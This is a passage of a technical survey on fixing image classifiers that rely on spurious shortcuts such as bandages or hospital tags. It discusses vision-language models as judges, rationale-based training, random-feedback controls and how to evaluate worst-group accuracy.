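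In the knee X-ray training set, a hospital tag, the letter L or R, appears in 50% of the images from healthy patients but only 2.5% of those from arthritic patients. The table compares the method with three standard remedies that use no explanations. All figures are percentages, and those for the corrected models are averages over seven runs.

| Method | Skin, average | Skin, worst group | Knee, average | Knee, worst group |
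|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.0 | 23.0 | 58.8 | 3.0 |
| LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment | 74.9 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| Training on equal-sized groups | 63.8 | 50.9 | 48.7 | 34.6 |
| Retraining the last layer | 68.7 | 17.7 | 57.1 | 2.6 |
| Extra weight on difficult images | 72.4 | 31.0 | 56.9 | 4.7 |

The method improved accuracy on the worst group in both datasets, while average accuracy stayed about the same. This is a worthwhile gain for so little human effort, but it didn't fix either model. The corrected knee classifier still misclassifies four out of five arthritic knees with a tag, and the skin classifier misclassifies more than half of the malignant lesions with bandages.

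Training on equal-sized groups did better on the worst group in both datasets but much worse on average. The skin data contain only ten malignant lesions with bandages, so four equal groups would leave 40 training images. With a few hundred images from the rare group, this approach might have been much more competitive.

The medical experiments don't include masks drawn by people, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the model's verdicts instead of an expert's. A test on digits with grey squares did include exact masks. Verdicts on 256 of its 48,000 training images gave results close to those with the exact masks, though a grey square in a corner is about the easiest artifact to recognise.

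Retraining also made the skin classifier slightly less sensitive to changes that affect the whole image. Lower contrast, blur and altered brightness still reduced its accuracy, but by 2 to 6 points less than before. This may help when images come from different cameras, although none of these changes was a shortcut in the training data.

### How the method depends on its parts

Koebler and colleagues repeated the knee experiment with different judging models, and with regions from SAM instead of attribution clusters. The last column gives the change in worst-group accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over seven runs.

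| Judging model and regions | Verdict accuracy | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, attribution clusters | 100% | 20 ± 9 |
| GPT-4o, attribution clusters | 87% | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-4o, SAM regions | 87% | 11 ± 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, attribution clusters | 42% | 9 ± 2 |

Of two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Scout gave accurate verdicts 88% of the time and Qwen3 46%. A project that can't send patients' images to an outside company could therefore run Llama 4 Scout itself, but it should test the model first.

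SAM's regions gave a smaller gain even though the verdicts were equally accurate. SAM often put the hospital tag and part of the knee in the same region, and a single yes or no can't be right for both. Clusters of attribution separate the tag from the knee when the classifier uses both and they are far enough apart. The clusters don't follow edges, though, so a bandage touching a lesion may still end up in the same cluster.

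The number of regions matters for the same reason. Verdict accuracy was 68% with three regions, 84% with five and 86% with seven or nine. With only three, one region on a skin image could cover much of both the bandage and the lesion.

Choosing images with confident predictions helped to find the tags. Of the knee images chosen this way, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the images with the highest entropy. In a set of 256, that is about 143 tagged images, compared with 64 from random sampling. The advantage depends on the classifier having learned the shortcut well, and the comparison covers only one artifact.

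In the main text, Koebler and colleagues define verdict accuracy as the share of regions flagged as irrelevant that contain part of the artifact. This reflects false alarms but not missed shortcuts. Suppose 100 regions contain a tag, and the judge flags 50 regions, 45 of which contain one. Its verdict accuracy is 90%, although it missed 55 of the 100 regions with a tag.

The paper's appendix gives the opposite definition, the share of artifact-containing regions that the judge flags. By that measure the same judge would score 45%, and false alarms wouldn't count. The same figures appear in both places, so it is unclear whether they reflect false alarms or missed tags. A false alarm penalises the classifier for using part of the knee, while a missed tag leaves the shortcut unpenalised in that image.

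GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were only 42% accurate, but using them still produced a little over half of GPT-4o's gain. Either the method tolerates many mistakes, or some of the gain comes from the extra training and not from the verdicts. The paper has no run with random verdicts to separate these possibilities.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging to review examples from both datasets. The reviewers agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and with its written reasoning in 87%. In 86%, they found that retraining had brought the classifier's explanations closer to what they expected. These results support the model's verdicts on visible objects such as tags and bandages, but they are weaker evidence about medical relevance, which dermatologists or radiologists would need to judge.

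### What people still have to supply

The class descriptions are short, and the one for malignant lesions mentions asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a large diameter. But the critic's prompts also name the artifact. The skin-lesion prompt describes bandages as colourful patches that should not count as relevant, and the knee prompt likewise excludes the letters L and R. The method therefore saves the work of marking a known shortcut in each image, but these experiments don't show that it can discover an unknown one.

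The skin experiment comes closer to covering unknown shortcuts because its judge only checks whether each region focuses on the lesion. Anything outside the lesion counts as irrelevant, including shadows and reflections that nobody mentioned. This is effectively an object mask, with the same risk of excluding useful skin around the lesion. The knee experiment uses something closer to an artifact mask, because the judge can't identify which part of a knee matters for the diagnosis and so is prompted to reject only the tags.

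Good descriptions can be hard to write because, as Koebler and colleagues acknowledge, experts may recognise a disease by intuition and struggle to put it into words. They describe benign lesions as covering a small part of the image and malignant ones as covering a large part, but that share depends on the camera's distance as well as the lesion's size. A judge that applied the description literally could therefore accept an effect of camera distance as medical evidence.

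### Describing a shortcut to a person

A vision-language model can also describe what a classifier uses and leave the decision to a person. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches.

Software sorts the images into two clusters by their activations in the network's last block, then picks out patches that are typical of one cluster and unlike those in the other. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes these patches, and a language model summarises the descriptions. For the skin-lesion data, one summary mentioned blue and yellow circles on white backgrounds. From this summary, a person can decide once that the cluster represents a shortcut. The software then removes similar patches from every image and retrains the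 last layer on what remains.

The table shows the results, in percent, before and after correction. The third dataset contains photographs of cartons and storage chests, and Chinese watermarks often appear on the cartons.

| Images | Artifact | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Bandages | 51.7 → 74.7 | 86.2 → 88.7 |
| Knee X-rays | Hospital tags | 37.3 → 81.7 | 76.5 → 81.0 |
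| Cartons and chests | Watermarks | 69.0 → 87.0 | 91.2 → 95.3 |

These worst-group accuracies are much better than those Koebler and colleagues achieved with the same kinds of artifact, and each correction took about two minutes or less on a laptop. However, the networks and training sets differ, and the original transformers were already more accurate. For the knee X-rays, removing the tags from the images accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since worst-group accuracy was 80.0% without retraining. The software removed at least one patch from every X-ray with a tag and from none of those without. For the skin lesions, it removed patches from 90% of the images with a bandage and 5% of those without.

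Kuhn and colleagues used a statistical rule to choose the shortcut cluster in all their accuracy experiments, so none of these gains came from LLaVA. The rule looks for a cluster in which most images have the same label and the classifier confidently predicts that label even for the exceptions. If the classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 for every image with a bandage, the squared error is 0.0025 for a benign lesion and 0.90 for a malignant one. A large gap between these errors suggests a shortcut, but measuring it requires some of the exceptions, and the validation set for the skin lesions contained only about one malignant image with a bandage.

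In a separate test, 50 people read the descriptions without seeing any images and picked the one most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. Kuhn and colleagues had already checked that the correct answer was among the options. The language models also generated "shortcuts" for the other cluster, such as the presence of skin or a pattern of bones. A person therefore still has to reject plausible but wrong suggestions, though one decision covers the whole dataset.

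The method found the wrong features on a set of celebrity photographs, where the intended shortcut was gender. The typical patches showed the colour of people's clothes, jewellery and neckties. These may be shortcuts too, but removing them wouldn't stop the classifier from using the face to tell men from women.

### Methods from 2026

In more recent work, language models do other parts of the annotator's job. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), a language model lists features that should identify each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. Grounding DINO and SAM then outline these features, and further training rewards attribution inside the outlines and penalises it elsewhere. Training on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, improved accuracy on five collections of unusual photographs and drawings. It also helped with classes outside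 the 500.

The language model might include the shortcut in its list. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow useful context, such as "water" as evidence for a duck, but in the waterbird problem the classifier should ignore water. The method discards features that appear in too few images of a class, but water appears behind nearly every waterbird, so the method would keep it. Somebody who knows the classifier's purpose should read the list before training starts, which is a small job compared with marking images.

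*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the teacher for counterfactuals. For each edit, the model receives the original image, the edited image and a map of the difference, and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the class. The method takes the majority answer across several images edited in the same way. It then adds images with irrelevant changes to the training data, as in counterfactual knowledge distillation.

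Voting helps only if the model makes different mistakes on different images. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 84% of the time. But if the model wrongly associates larger follicles with a different class, it will make the same mistake all five times.

A language model can even judge a network's internal directions without seeing an image. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes each of 4,096 directions in CLIP's last four layers with five concepts. GPT-5-mini then scores from 1 to 5 how closely those concepts relate to backgrounds or locations, and software removes every direction that scores 3 or more. Inspecting all the directions by hand would take just under six hours at five seconds each, which is tedious but possible, although the paper calls it intractable. A person could at least check the directions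 marked for removal.

Language guidance seems to help more with some shortcuts than with others. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports improvements on three datasets, especially on waterbirds and on celebrity photographs with a hair-colour shortcut. In the third dataset, each class has a different colour tint, and directing the classifier towards the object can't remove the tint.

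### Language models as rationale writers

For text, a language model can write the reasons for a label. In *XAL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to do this for six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet supports wearing masks. ChatGPT wrote short explanations rather than marking words in the text. For each training text, it explained the correct label and, as a bad example, a wrong one. The classifier learned to predict the label and to score the good explanation higher than the bad one.

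If $s_0$ is the score of the good explanation and $s_r$ is the score of bad explanation $r$, the extra loss is:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r>0} \max(0,\ s_r - s_0)$$

Each score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the explanation. If the good explanation scores −2.0 and the bad one scores −1.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero once the good explanation scores higher.

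With 500 training texts chosen by the same rule, adding explanations raised the F1 score modestly, by 0.8 to 3.6 points, on five tasks and lowered it by 0.4 on the sixth. Using the classifier's own explanation scores to choose the texts improved the results further. Luo and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut in any of the tasks, so the results don't show whether explanations would stop a classifier from relying on one.

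ChatGPT's explanations also appeared to work better than those of three PhD students who specialised in language processing. Luo and colleagues tested this only on restaurant reviews, but they label the students' five scores with the names of five different tasks. The scores rise steadily from 62.1 to 71.6, so they are probably for training sets of 100 to 500 reviews. If so, the students' explanations scored higher with 100 reviews (62.1 against 60.8), and ChatGPT's scored higher with 500 (73.2 against 71.6).

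This is weak evidence that a language model writes better rationales than people, because the students also replaced the original labels with their own. Luo and colleagues suggest that inconsistent annotation may explain the lower scores. A fair comparison would have kept the labels fixed.

For budgeting, a more useful result from the same study is that a classifier given 1,500 additional texts labelled by ChatGPT did worse than an ordinary one trained on 500 correct labels alone. It scored about 7 to 26 points lower on all four tasks tested. ChatGPT was therefore more useful for explaining known labels than for supplying new ones. More capable models would presumably make fewer labelling mistakes, so these figures are out of date.

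The wrong-label explanations also show why a convincing explanation is little evidence that the label, or the choice of relevant words, is correct. For a tweet that mocked people who complain about masks, ChatGPT wrote fluent explanations of why the tweet supported masks, why it opposed them, and why it was neutral.

### Shortcuts in the judging model

The main objection to using a vision-language model as a judge is that it may rely on shortcuts too. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models recognise objects by their surroundings. For each object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each one. The researchers then compared the models' answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

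Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of unusual settings, such as a warehouse. It also falsely reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random photographs. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0% to 67.6% when the most influential cue was missing. These are worst-case figures, because Hosseini and colleagues tried up to 32 cues for each object and reported the one with the largest effect. But they found substantial effects in all five models, including the 2026 model Qwen-3.5-9B.

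False detections are a particular concern for explanation feedback. If a judging model has learned to associate X-rays with a hospital tag in the corner, it may report a tag that isn't there, and the mask will cover a harmless region. A model may also miss a bandage in a kind of image where bandages are rare. In the skin data, malignant lesions rarely appear with bandages, and the images where they do are the ones where a correct judgment matters most.

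*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of misleading cues. In one example, the photograph shows a person with an umbrella on a sunny day, and the model answers that it is raining. On 124 such questions, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

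The scores fell below chance partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had failed, and similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. But the weakness also appeared on newly generated images with the same misleading cues, where the best model scored 51.5%, far below its 82% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues' method of building the test provides more direct evidence about judging. They asked GPT-4o which of its 11,225 mistakes were due to a misleading cue, and it selected 1,717. Human reviewers agreed on only 194 of these, or 11%. Explaining a wrong answer to an open question is harder than deciding whether a region contains a bandage, and the reviewers may have been strict. Even so, a project that asked a model to find unknown shortcuts could expect many false alarms.

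With specialist images, the critic may also assess a region without examining it closely. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that scores on medical question-answering benchmarks overstate how much medical vision-language models use the image, because they can often answer from the text. The critic in Koebler and colleagues' method receives a lot of text, including the correct label, a description of the class and the usual position of the artifact, and could produce a plausible assessment from that alone. A simple test would be to swap the photographs and leave the text unchanged. If the critic is using the images, its verdicts should change.

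### Replies and newer models

A judge probably has an easier task than the classifier when the artifact is a visible, everyday object. The prompt gives the correct label, so the judge doesn't have to diagnose the lesion, and recognising a bandage takes no medical training. This argument is much weaker for tissue samples, where someone without training in pathology may be unable to tell an artifact from a sign of disease, and a general-purpose model may have the same difficulty.

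Telling the model about possible shortcuts may also help, although the evidence conflicts. Hosseini and colleagues found that naming the misleading cue made little difference. Yang and colleagues asked models to list possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. This raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 42% and two other models' scores by about 14 points each. Koebler and colleagues' prompts resemble those of Yang and colleagues, since they name the artifact and ask the model to describe each region before giving a verdict.

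Further training can reduce the judge's own shortcuts more. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated images with misleading cues. Its score on kinds of cue it hadn't seen before rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. A project would have to check that such a model had not become worse at recognising the lesion.

There is also a mathematical reply. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, showed that a biased captioning model can still reveal which features are more common in one set of images than in another. Suppose it mentions a bandage in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have one and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If the true share of images with a bandage is $q$, the expected share of captions that mention one is:

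$$\beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,q$$

For two sets of images with true shares $q_1$ and $q_2$, the $\beta$ terms cancel, and the expected difference between the captions is $(\alpha - \beta)(q_1 - q_2)$. If $\alpha > \beta$, this has the same sign as the true difference.

In Koebler and colleagues' skin data, 50% of the benign images and 0.6% of the malignant ones have a bandage. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 45% of the benign captions and 10% of the malignant ones would mention a bandage. The captions understate the difference but still show that bandages are more common with benign lesions.

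The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in both sets, but the results of Hosseini and colleagues cast doubt on this. Suppose 20% of the images in each class show a ruler and $\alpha$ is 0.8, but the model falsely reports a ruler in 5% of the other benign images and 25% of the other malignant ones. The captions would then mention rulers for 20% of the benign images and 36% of the malignant ones, which suggests a shortcut that isn't in the data. The result also concerns averages over many images, which can help find a shortcut, as Parent and colleagues intend, but making a mask requires a correct verdict on each region.

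Newer models give more accurate verdicts. GPT-5's verdicts on the knee X-rays were 100% accurate, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, at half the price per input token. Most of the models in the studies above have since been replaced, so their exact error rates are no longer a good guide to current models.

The classifier improved much less than the verdicts did. The worst-group gain was 20 points with GPT-5 and 16 with GPT-4o, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even with GPT-5, worst-group accuracy reached only about 23%. If its verdicts were as good as the score suggests, an even better judge would make little difference, and something else must be limiting accuracy, perhaps the shape of the regions, the number of images judged or the loss.

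A person can check the judge for both kinds of mistake by reviewing fifty regions it flagged and fifty it accepted as relevant, which would take about eight minutes at five seconds per region. The accepted regions are needed because any missed shortcuts would be among them. As with automatic masks, the sample should include every available image from the rare group, where a model that expects the usual combination of class and artifact is most likely to be wrong.

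## Checking that the feedback caused the improvement

A retrained model can score better for reasons unrelated to what the annotator marked, such as extra training, a side effect of the new loss or a lucky run. If random feedback would have helped just as much, the annotation was wasted. The attribution maps can also improve while the predictions still depend on the shortcut. In that case, only the explanations look better, and people may trust the model more than they should.

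### Better maps or changed behaviour

Dembinsky and colleagues tested how often better maps and better behaviour go together. They placed Fashion-MNIST garments on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that matched the garment, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class, out of ten, in 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same shortcut, and another had a random one, so it matched the class only 10% of the time.

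Because the researchers built the images themselves, they had an exact mask of every garment. They used the masks in four different losses, each added to the classification loss with a weight $\lambda$. Two of them change the images the model trains on:

- **Sufficiency** trains the model to classify a copy of the image that shows only the garment on a plain background.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to give all ten classes the same probability when the garment is covered.

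The other two act on the attribution map. Invariance penalises attribution outside the garment, much like the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, and alignment rewards maps that resemble the mask.

Let $M_i$ be 1 for garment pixels and 0 elsewhere, $x_M$ the garment-only copy, $p_y$ the probability of the correct class, and $a_i$ pixel $i$'s share of the attribution. Sufficiency and invariance are then:

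$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log p_y(x_M) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_i (1 - M_i)\,a_i$$

Sufficiency is low only if the model can recognise the garment when shown nothing else. Invariance is low whenever the map is concentrated on the garment, even if the prediction still changes with the background.

The two losses on the map raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. Nearly all of that benefit came from sufficiency, since uncertainty rarely helped.

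The 14-point improvement is less impressive than it looks, because training optimised almost the same quantity that the researchers then measured: the share of attribution on the garment is one minus the invariance loss. The maps also improved most when the researchers computed them from gradients, as they had during training. The improvement was smaller and less consistent with LIME and other methods that alter the image. A project that reports better maps should therefore compute them with a different method from the one it used in training.

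A more direct test of behaviour used two sets of altered images, one showing only the garment and the other only the shortcut. Suppose a model classifies 40% of the garment-only images correctly and 90% of the shortcut-only images. If retraining changes these figures to 60% and 50%, the model relies more on the garment than before. Sufficiency produced this shift most reliably, mainly for the patch and for backgrounds that closely matched the class.

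Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is how well a map identifies the pixels that affect the prediction. They erased the highlighted pixels first, then repeated the test erasing them last, and compared how soon the prediction changed. For the patch with a 95% match, combining all four losses improved accuracy, the maps and the model's reliance on the garment, but fidelity fell. They attribute this to the maps moving further towards the garment than the model's behaviour did. High fidelity isn't a sign of a repaired model either, because an accurate map of a faulty model highlights the shortcut.

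The accuracy gains are best cases because, for each setting, the researchers chose $\lambda$ from five values by accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts. A real project may not have such a test set. Picking the best of five noisy results also tends to produce a small gain even if the loss has no effect, so part of the 1.6 points may be due to chance.

### How to use a mask

A mask costs the same however the engineer uses it, so these results favour altering the training images before trying a penalty. The software can use a lesion mask to add a copy of each photograph in which everything except the lesion is plain, or a bandage mask to fill the bandage with artificial skin. Neither change will help much if the shortcut overlaps the lesion or tints the whole image. Penalties on the map compared better with image changes when the shortcut was a tint, but their gains were still small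 and inconsistent.

The original images should stay in the training set. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect pneumonia using only X-rays with the pixels outside the marked regions scrambled, then tested it on normal X-rays. With no shortcut in the data, its AUC was 0.50 (chance level), compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

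### Random-feedback controls

The best-known warning about wasted annotation comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. These models often learn the most common answer to each type of question and ignore the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset was designed to expose this by having different common answers in its training and test sets. HINT and a related method, SCR, seemed to reduce the problem by training the model to rely on image regions that people considered relevant.

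*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with useless regions. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |
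| Random, changed at every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The human feedback did not measurably contribute to the gain of eight or nine points. Accuracy on the training questions had fallen from 84% to between 70 and 76%, which suggests that both methods worked by making the model less likely to give the common answers. Shrestha and colleagues then reached 48.9% with a loss that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data.

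Later work showed that human regions can help. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined the four kinds of loss that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately. On computer-generated scenes where the common answers differed between training and testing, accuracy was 36.8% without regions, 43.8% with correct regions and 33.3% with random ones. Most earlier methods still did no better than models trained without regions.

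These results also show why a random control isn't enough by itself. Correct regions beat random ones by 10.5 points, but part of that difference came from the random regions making the model worse. The gain was 7.0 points over using no regions, and only 4.7 points over training on extra copies of the images with random parts hidden, which needs no annotation.

Alignment alone added 4.8 points in this study, far more than Dembinsky and colleagues found for losses on the map. This may be because these models receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so the loss can act on each object separately. But Ying and colleagues also found that a map's agreement with human regions was related to correct answers only when the map had high fidelity.

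Feedback can also fail because it never reaches the model in a usable form. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the model's input included all the relevant objects for only 30% of their training questions, because the object detector had missed or misidentified objects in the others. When they supplied the missing objects during training, the gain from VisFIS on questions whose common answers differed from those in training rose from 0.9 to 3.3 points. Before concluding that annotation was useless, an engineer should check that the masks still match the images after resizing and cropping.

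For an image classifier, a good control is to give each image the mask from another image. This keeps the usual size and position of the masks but breaks their connection to what the image shows. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used such a control when training a vision transformer on records of where people look in photographs. On all five measures, the correct records brought the model's attention closer to people's than the shuffled records did, while classification accuracy stayed the same. The shuffled records still produced over a quarter of the change in how concentrated the attention was.

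Shuffling masks between images works poorly if the object is always in the same place. If every lesion is in the centre, for example, another image's mask is nearly correct, so the engineer should also move the masks within the images.

If shuffled feedback helps about as much as real feedback, given the same tuning and number of runs, this suggests that the content of the feedback did not cause the improvement. CDEP failed a similar test that used misplaced masks. For yes/no feedback, the equivalent control is a teacher that answers at random. These controls take computing time but require no annotation.

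### Tests with the shortcut absent or reversed

A model retrained on real feedback can outperform one retrained on random feedback and still keep much of its reliance on the shortcut. Measuring the remaining reliance requires test images in which the shortcut no longer indicates the right answer. The shortcut can be absent, random or reversed. Reversal is the most severe test because a model that relies on the shortcut will score below chance.

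Viviano and colleagues built two chest X-ray tasks in which a shortcut in the training data is reversed in the test data. In the first, most training patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection of X-rays, while most test patients with the condition came from another. In the second, 90% of the training images with pneumonia showed the chest from one direction, and this proportion was reversed in the test images. The table gives the AUC on the test sets and the overlap between the attribution map and the expert's region, both averaged over ten runs.

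| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only images with scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff trains the network to have similar internal activations whether or not the surroundings are scrambled. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores and penalises it outside the region.

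For pneumonia, GradMask gave the best maps, but its predictions were no better than chance. ActDiff gave the best predictions, even though its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. Anyone choosing a model by its maps would therefore have wrongly picked GradMask. The validation images also had the reversed shortcut, so even these results may be better than a real project could expect.

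Retraining has failed this test if the model is still much less accurate with the shortcut reversed than with it present. A lower score on the ordinary test set isn't a failure in itself. Ideally, the comparison includes a model trained on data without the shortcut. Such models had an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia, so none of the methods had fully solved the enlarged-heart task.

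### Worst-group accuracy

An average over a reversed or balanced test set can rise because one group improved a lot while another got worse. The engineer should report each group's accuracy before and after retraining, and identify the worst group each time. Retraining counts as a failure if the lowest accuracy hasn't risen, even if the group that used to be worst has improved.

Small test groups make a model's lowest group score look worse than it is. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of four groups, and each group has 50 test images. The lowest of the four scores will average about 74% by chance alone, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested on the same images.

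### Inserting the artifact into clean images

If the rare group has too few images, an engineer can make more by adding the artifact to clean ones. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes adding the artifact to every test image of every class. The two versions of the test set then differ only in the artifact, so any difference in accuracy is due to the artifact. If accuracy is 85% on the clean images and 65% with the artifact, a clinic where 30% of the images contain it should expect about 79%.

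Nauta and colleagues used insertion to check a repair as well as to expose the original fault. They filled the coloured patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the skin-lesion classifier. The table gives the share of images classified correctly. Only the benign test images originally had patches.

| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
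| Benign, patch removed | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no patch | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Inserting patches into malignant images shows that the retrained classifier would still miss nearly half of the cancers beside a patch. A project that only tested removing patches from benign images would not have found this problem, because that test suggests the repair was almost perfect.

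The model fails the insertion test if adding the artifact lowers accuracy more than a harmless change to the same area does, such as adding the artificial skin Nauta and colleagues used for comparison. They discarded 131 of the 492 malignant images because the inserted patch overlapped the lesion. Checking all 492 for overlap would take about 41 minutes at five seconds each.

A drop doesn't prove that the model still associates the artifact with one class. The retrained classifier's training data contained no patches, so the drop may have occurred because the patch was unfamiliar. Inserting a different unfamiliar object would help distinguish between these explanations, though the classifier would be unsafe around patches either way.

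### How many test images each group needs

If a model classifies a share $\hat{p}$ of a group's $n$ test images correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Suppose a retrained classifier correctly labels 45 of 100 malignant lesions with bandages. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 / 100} \approx 0.050$, so the 95% confidence interval is 45% plus or minus about 10 points, or 35 to 55%. The table gives the margin for other group sizes, but its first row is only a rough guide because the formula is unreliable for very small groups.

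| Test images in the group | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±25 points |
| 25 | ±20 | ±16 |
| 50 | ±14 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±8 |
| 200 | ±7 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±4 |

About 100 images per group is a reasonable minimum. That is enough to detect a large improvement, but not to choose between two methods that differ by five points. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many images.

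Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose accuracy on 100 images rises from 50% to 62%, because retraining corrected 20 mistakes and introduced 8 new ones. If $b$ is the number corrected and $c$ the number introduced, the interval for the gain is:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The estimated gain is 12 points, plus or minus 10, so it is probably real. With a separate set of 100 images for each model, the margin would be about 14 points and the interval would include zero.

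Neither interval includes the variation between training runs. In Koebler and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, the worst-group gain had a standard deviation of 6 points over seven runs, so a project team should repeat the training as well as collect enough images.

Finding the images can take far longer than giving the feedback did. In Koebler and colleagues' training set, ten of the 1,800 malignant lesions have bandages. At that rate, finding 100 would mean looking through 18,000 malignant images, which takes 20 hours at four seconds each, even if the diagnoses are already known. Pasting bandages into clean images is much faster, although a few dozen real examples would still help check that the pasted ones have a similar effect.

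### Tuning without misleading data

Someone also has to choose the strength of the penalty and when to stop training, and these choices can matter as much as the feedback. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports differences of about 10, 16 and 25 points in worst-group accuracy between the best and worst settings of one method on three datasets. Searching for good settings also takes computing time. Dembinsky and colleagues did 25 training runs for each combination of loss and dataset, using five penalty strengths with five random seeds each.

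The wrong settings score better on validation images that contain the same shortcut as the training images. For example, an engineer might compare a weak penalty with a strong one on 400 validation images in roughly the proportions of the bandage data.

| Group | Images | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, bandage | 100 | 99% | 88% |
| Benign, no bandage | 100 | 88% | 88% |
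| Malignant, no bandage | 199 | 91% | 88% |
| Malignant, bandage | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Expected overall accuracy | 400 | 92% | 88% |

The percentages are the models' true accuracies. Choosing by overall accuracy would select the model with the weak penalty, which scores four points higher but misses 80% of the malignant lesions with bandages. Choosing by worst-group accuracy is hardly better here, because the score for the last group can only be 0 or 100%.

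*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) describes the same problem more generally. A setting that leaves the model using the shortcut will probably have the highest validation accuracy, so the engineer will choose it. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that tuning several methods by average accuracy sharply reduced their worst-group accuracy on waterbirds and celebrity photographs. In a similar test on celebrity photographs, *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) found that many methods did worse than ordinary training.

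These studies concern methods that don't use explanations, but a penalty on attribution maps has the same weakness. Published results can hide how much annotation a method needs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) points out that several methods described as needing no group labels for training still use them for tuning. Delzer and Bender add that many evaluations had plenty of validation images from the rare groups, which makes the methods look more robust than they would be in practice.

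It is less clear how many validation images tuning needs. *Just Train Twice* still achieved high worst-group accuracy with a tenth or a twentieth of the original validation set. But *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning across several groups, found that tuning by the worst group was unreliable with small samples and that overall loss was often a better guide. With a strong shortcut, overall loss would favour the faulty model, so a safer compromise may be to average the groups with equal weight and compare only a few widely spaced settings. If there are no unbiased images, feedback accuracy could substitute, but it requires more verdicts.

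The validation images must be separate from the test images. Otherwise, the engineer will tend to pick a setting that happened to do well on the test images, and the reported accuracy will be too high. With 100 test images and 50 validation images in each of four groups, a project needs 600 images whose class and shortcut are both known.

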